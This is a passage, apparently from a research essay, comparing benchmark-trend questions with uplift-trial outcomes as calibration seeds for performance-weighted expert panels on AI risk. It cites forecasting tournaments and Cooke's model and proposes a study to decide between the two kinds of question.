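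Questions about trend facts are easier to answer without much judgment, because anyone can look up the latest figure and extend the line. AI assistants may add to this problem by giving experts good answers to copy. The systems that match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions are mostly specialised, but Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind them. It is less clear how well any of these systems handle conditional forecasts, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. If they are worse at predicting effects, experts will gain less from copying their answers about experiments.

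The last row of the table is not clear-cut. An expert can predict an experiment's result by extrapolating from earlier experiments, as the forecasters of METR's programmer trial may have done. Predicting a benchmark score can also require a causal judgment, such as whether more computing power will keep improving the models.

### The case for experiments

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on what AI would change. According to Jackson and colleagues, one effective way to model these risks is to map the causal paths from a hazard to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each path is. Many steps on these paths are effects, such as how much more often an attacker would succeed with an AI model, or how much a safeguard would reduce that. An uplift trial measures an effect of this kind, but someone could predict every benchmark score for next year and still have no idea how large the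 effect is.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend thinking of expert judgment as a way to get the results of experiments that are feasible in principle but not in practice. Describing the impractical experiment makes the target question clearer. It also often brings to mind similar experiments that somebody has run but not published, and these can become calibration questions.

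A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that experts disagree more about the effects of AI progress than about its speed. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold before 2029, while ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%. When asked to assume that AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups gave almost the same medians, 20.5% and 18%.

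The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow the acceleration. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year. The AI experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that the acceleration had happened. With only 18 respondents the figures are rough, but they suggest that testing the respondents on trends would have missed most of their disagreement.

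One objection is that the experiments people can actually run also miss most of the target question. No trial can show whether rapid AI progress would double the world's energy use. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed recognised that the novices' laboratory trial covered only part of the path to an outbreak. A trial also uses particular models, while the target question usually concerns models that don't exist yet. An expert could therefore judge the 2025 models accurately without knowing how good the 2028 models will be.

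### The case for trend facts

An organiser can write 30 trend questions about benchmarks, revenue, computing power and users in a few days, and most will have answers within a year at almost no cost. Thirty questions separate good forecasters from poor ones much better than ten do. Many of the most important forecasts about AI are also about trends, such as when AI will reach a given level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It argues that nobody can calibrate forecasters directly on the arrival of human-level AI, so they need questions that can be answered sooner.

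But 30 trend facts contain much less information than 30 unrelated questions, because a general speed-up in AI raises many of them at once. In the scoring example, ten questions with a correlation of 0.7 were equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and the same can happen with ten benchmarks.

A simple rule that extends the current trend may also do better than the experts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters failed to beat such a rule. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the rule. The rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events or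 slow-moving quantities, so its advantage might be smaller on AI questions alone. Still, an expert could earn a high score on trend facts just by extending current trends.

The tournament also offers the most direct evidence of how accuracy on trend questions relates to risk forecasts. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters may still have judged those risks better, but nobody can check that yet. An organiser who gave them more weight would have had little reason to expect a consistently higher or lower combined estimate. The questions also covered nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so the scores measured much more than skill at predicting AI.

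### Too little expected of the models, too much of the people using them

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI on benchmark questions and overestimated it on questions about the 2025 uplift trials.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in virology experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute checked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

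*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. His own forecasts were more bullish than most but still far too low on two benchmarks, FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench Pro (programming).

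| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | After 2030 (most participants) | By April 2025 |
| Novices with AI who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% (median) | 5.2% |
| Change in programmers' time per task with AI | 38% less (machine-learning experts' average) | 19% more |

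Researchers underestimated progress in mathematics even more. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%.

Forecasters made both mistakes in virology. Most of the 2025 study's participants thought AI was at least five years from matching top virologists on a written test. A few months after AI had done so, another panel expected it to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, but it made no clear difference there. Someone who correctly predicted the test score might well have made a larger error on the trial, since a model that troubleshoots like a virologist sounds like a great help to a beginner.

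These two panels also suggest that experts may consider a benchmark very important before AI reaches it and much less important afterwards. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI then matched them, but the panel on the laboratory trial, surveyed after that, also gave a median of 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels had different members and the second question used a broader definition of an outbreak.

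Todd traces his mistakes to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also paid too little attention to how scores were growing exponentially. A score of 2% that doubles every six months reaches 64% after two and a half years, but someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every six months would predict 12%. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. A low score on a set of trend facts may therefore reflect one or two errors that an expert can fix, rather than poor judgment in general.

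The benchmark record may also look more one-sided than it is, because forecasts that put a milestone too late are proved wrong sooner than those that put it too early. If an expert predicts that AI will reach a milestone in 2031 and it does so in 2025, the mistake is clear immediately, while a forecast that was too early can take years to be proved wrong. The 2025 biorisk study covered 13 capabilities, and we won't know for some time which ones forecasters expected too early. Todd likewise scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October. This delay can't explain the whole pattern, because the tournament also asked about scores on three benchmarks, and models did better than expected on all three.

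Some trend forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. So a broad set of trend facts would penalise the most aggressive forecasters too. The evidence on the other side is thinner, consisting of two trials with models that are now well out of date.

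### How the choice could move a risk estimate

Different groups forecast best on the two kinds of question. On four AI benchmark questions in the tournament, including whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, domain experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. For the laboratory trial, superforecasters' forecasts were the most accurate and virologists' the least, though those differences could be due to chance. Superforecasters also tend to give much lower estimates of catastrophic risk, so a panel that tested its members on benchmarks could end up with a higher risk estimate than one that tested the same members on trials.

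Suppose three equally informative experts answer ten questions about trend facts and ten about trial outcomes. The optimist expects AI to do well on tests and help people greatly. The pessimist expects little of either. The mixed expert expects high test scores but small practical effects. As in 2025, benchmark scores then rise faster than most people expect, while the trials show smaller effects than expected.

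Where an expert's expectations fit the results, the interval counts are those of expert A in the earlier scoring example (1, 4, 4 and 1). Where they don't, the counts are expert B's (5, 3, 2 and 0) or the reverse. Cooke's formula then gives these calibration scores:

| Seeds | Optimist (risk estimate 10%) | Pessimist (0.5%) | Mixed expert (3%) | Panel's weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | – | – | – | 4.5% |
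| Ten trend facts | 0.83 | 0.0006 | 0.83 | 6.5% |
| Ten trial questions | 0.0006 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.8% |
| All 20 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.62 | 3.0% |

The panel's estimate is almost four times as high when the seed questions are trend facts as when they are trials, although no expert has changed their mind. With only one kind of seed question, the organiser can't tell the mixed expert from whichever of the other two happened to be right. Using both kinds shows that the optimist and the pessimist are each badly calibrated on half of the questions.

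Mixing trend facts with experimental outcomes helps only if the organiser gets the proportions right. An organiser who used whatever questions were available might end up with 18 on trends and two on experiments, and the optimist would again look excellent. It would be safer to score the two sets separately and be wary of anyone who does badly on either.

The example assumes that people who expect more from AI also see more risk. That fits the differences between superforecasters and AI experts, but it won't hold for everyone, because someone can expect AI to be both very capable and safe.

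### Whether skill on the seeds carries over

Either kind of seed is useful only if experts who answer the seeds well also do well on other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested this on 33 past panels. They repeatedly set the experts' weights using about 80% of a panel's seeds and scored the weighted forecast on the rest. The weighted forecast beat equal weights in 26 panels, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42.

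The performance-weighted forecast scored 3.4 times as high as the equal-weighted one, measured by calibration times informativeness, on the seed questions used to set the weights. On held-out questions it scored only 1.4 times as high, and that advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. In the 49 panels, the average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, both close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average. Performance weighting therefore mostly made the forecasts more precise without making them much less reliable, which is useful but doesn't establish whose risk estimate is right.

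Earlier tests had given weaker results. The decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, reset the weights using the others and predicted the one left out. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 panels but none in a larger set of 40.

Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If weights are proportional to the probability each expert gave the results, the two get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is left out, the remaining tosses include more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and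 the combined forecast gives tails only 32%. Likewise, when a head is left out, the combined forecast gives heads only 32%. Each test therefore gives more weight to the expert who was wrong about the missing toss, and over all ten tosses the combined forecasts give the results a probability about 100 times lower than the original 50% forecast does. This is a good reason to prefer tests that hold out several questions, though Cooke invented the weighting method and co-wrote both of the favourable studies.

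Even those tests show that the weights can depend heavily on which seeds an organiser uses. One panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. Setting the weights on different groups of 13 seeds gave eight of the experts some weight in at least one group, and seven of those eight ranged from no weight to all of it. If changing three questions of the same kind can shift the weights this much, changing the kind of question could easily do so too.

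Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differed in skill. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members 1,000 times, which would make no systematic difference if the differences in scores were due to luck. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce only two or three such panels. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

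None of these tests shows that skill carries over to questions unlike the seeds, because the held-out questions came from the same lists as the ones that set the weights and covered the same field in the same format. Cooke and colleagues warn that if the differences between experts come from something particular to the seed questions, the results might not extend to the targets. A panel could therefore do very well on this test with trend facts without learning anything about how well its members judge effects.

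Research on forecasting in general is more encouraging about whether skill carries over between kinds of question. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, cite a growing body of research suggesting that skill is a stable trait, and study it over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of questions, a correlation of about 0.87. Accuracy also carried over between unrelated studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform. If one general skill matters most, the kind of test question matters less, and organisers may as well use whichever is easier to prepare.

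But superforecasters have that general skill by definition, and they still did worst on questions about AI benchmarks. Across the tournament's 38 questions, they were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Their general skill didn't prevent a mistake about AI in particular, so a panel on AI also needs seed questions that can reveal such mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending track records to long-range questions as an open problem.

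### A test that could settle it

The obvious way to find out is to have the same people answer both kinds of question. An organiser could recruit 100 experts and superforecasters, perhaps from LEAP, a panel whose members already forecast trends. Each would give quantile forecasts for 24 trend facts and the outcomes of 24 separate experiments. The organiser would have to commission most of the experiments, which would be small, and add as many trials of people using AI as it could find. Participants would also answer the panel's risk questions at the start, before anyone knew their scores.

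Once the results were in, the analyst would draw 12 trend facts at random and use them to calculate one set of weights for the experts. A second set would come from 12 randomly drawn experiments and a third from six of each, with equal weights as the baseline. The analyst would score all four combined forecasts on the remaining trend facts and, separately, on the remaining experiments, then repeat this with many other random draws. Questions about the same benchmark or study should never be split between weighting and scoring.

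Comparing 12 experimental outcomes with 12 trend facts shows which kind is more informative per question. But 12 experiments might cost as much as 100 trend facts, so the study should also compare sets that cost the same, to help organisers decide how to spend their budget.

The analyst would also want to know whether the same people did well on both kinds. With 100 respondents, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.2. Short tests make a correlation look weaker than it is:

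observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trend test × reliability of experiment test).

A test's reliability is the correlation between people's scores on it and their scores on another test of the same kind and length. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between the skills they measure would appear as a correlation of only 0.4 between their scores. An analyst who didn't check the reliabilities could easily conclude that two short tests measure separate skills, when the low correlation is largely due to measurement error.

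Held-out questions can't show which weights are best for judging risk, so the panel should also forecast indicators that are closer to harm and will be known within two or three years. Examples include the success rate of novices in a larger laboratory trial with newer models, the number of serious cyberattacks in which investigators find that AI agents did most of the work, and how far a new safeguard reduces successful misuse. The organiser should include both annual counts and effects of interventions, so that neither people who are good at trends nor people who are good at experiments have an unfair advantage. The list should be fixed before any forecasts are collected.

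These results would favour different choices of seeds:

| Result | What an organiser should do |
|---|---|
| Experiment-based weights do better on the risk indicators and at least as well on held-out trend facts | Use experiments, and pay for them if necessary |
| Trend-based weights do at least as well on the risk indicators and on held-out experiments | Use trend facts, because they are cheaper |
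| Each set of weights does better only on its own kind of question | Match the seeds to the target, and use both kinds if the target involves both |
| No set of weights clearly beats equal weights | Weight everyone equally, and spend the money on more evidence about the target |

If the indicators disagree with the held-out questions, the indicators should count most, since they are closest to what the panel has to judge. But there will be few of them, and one surprising year could move several at once. The organiser should decide in advance how large a difference would show that one kind of question is better, and repeat the test with a later generation of models. Otherwise one kind may come out ahead only because it happened to suit the optimists or the pessimists that year.
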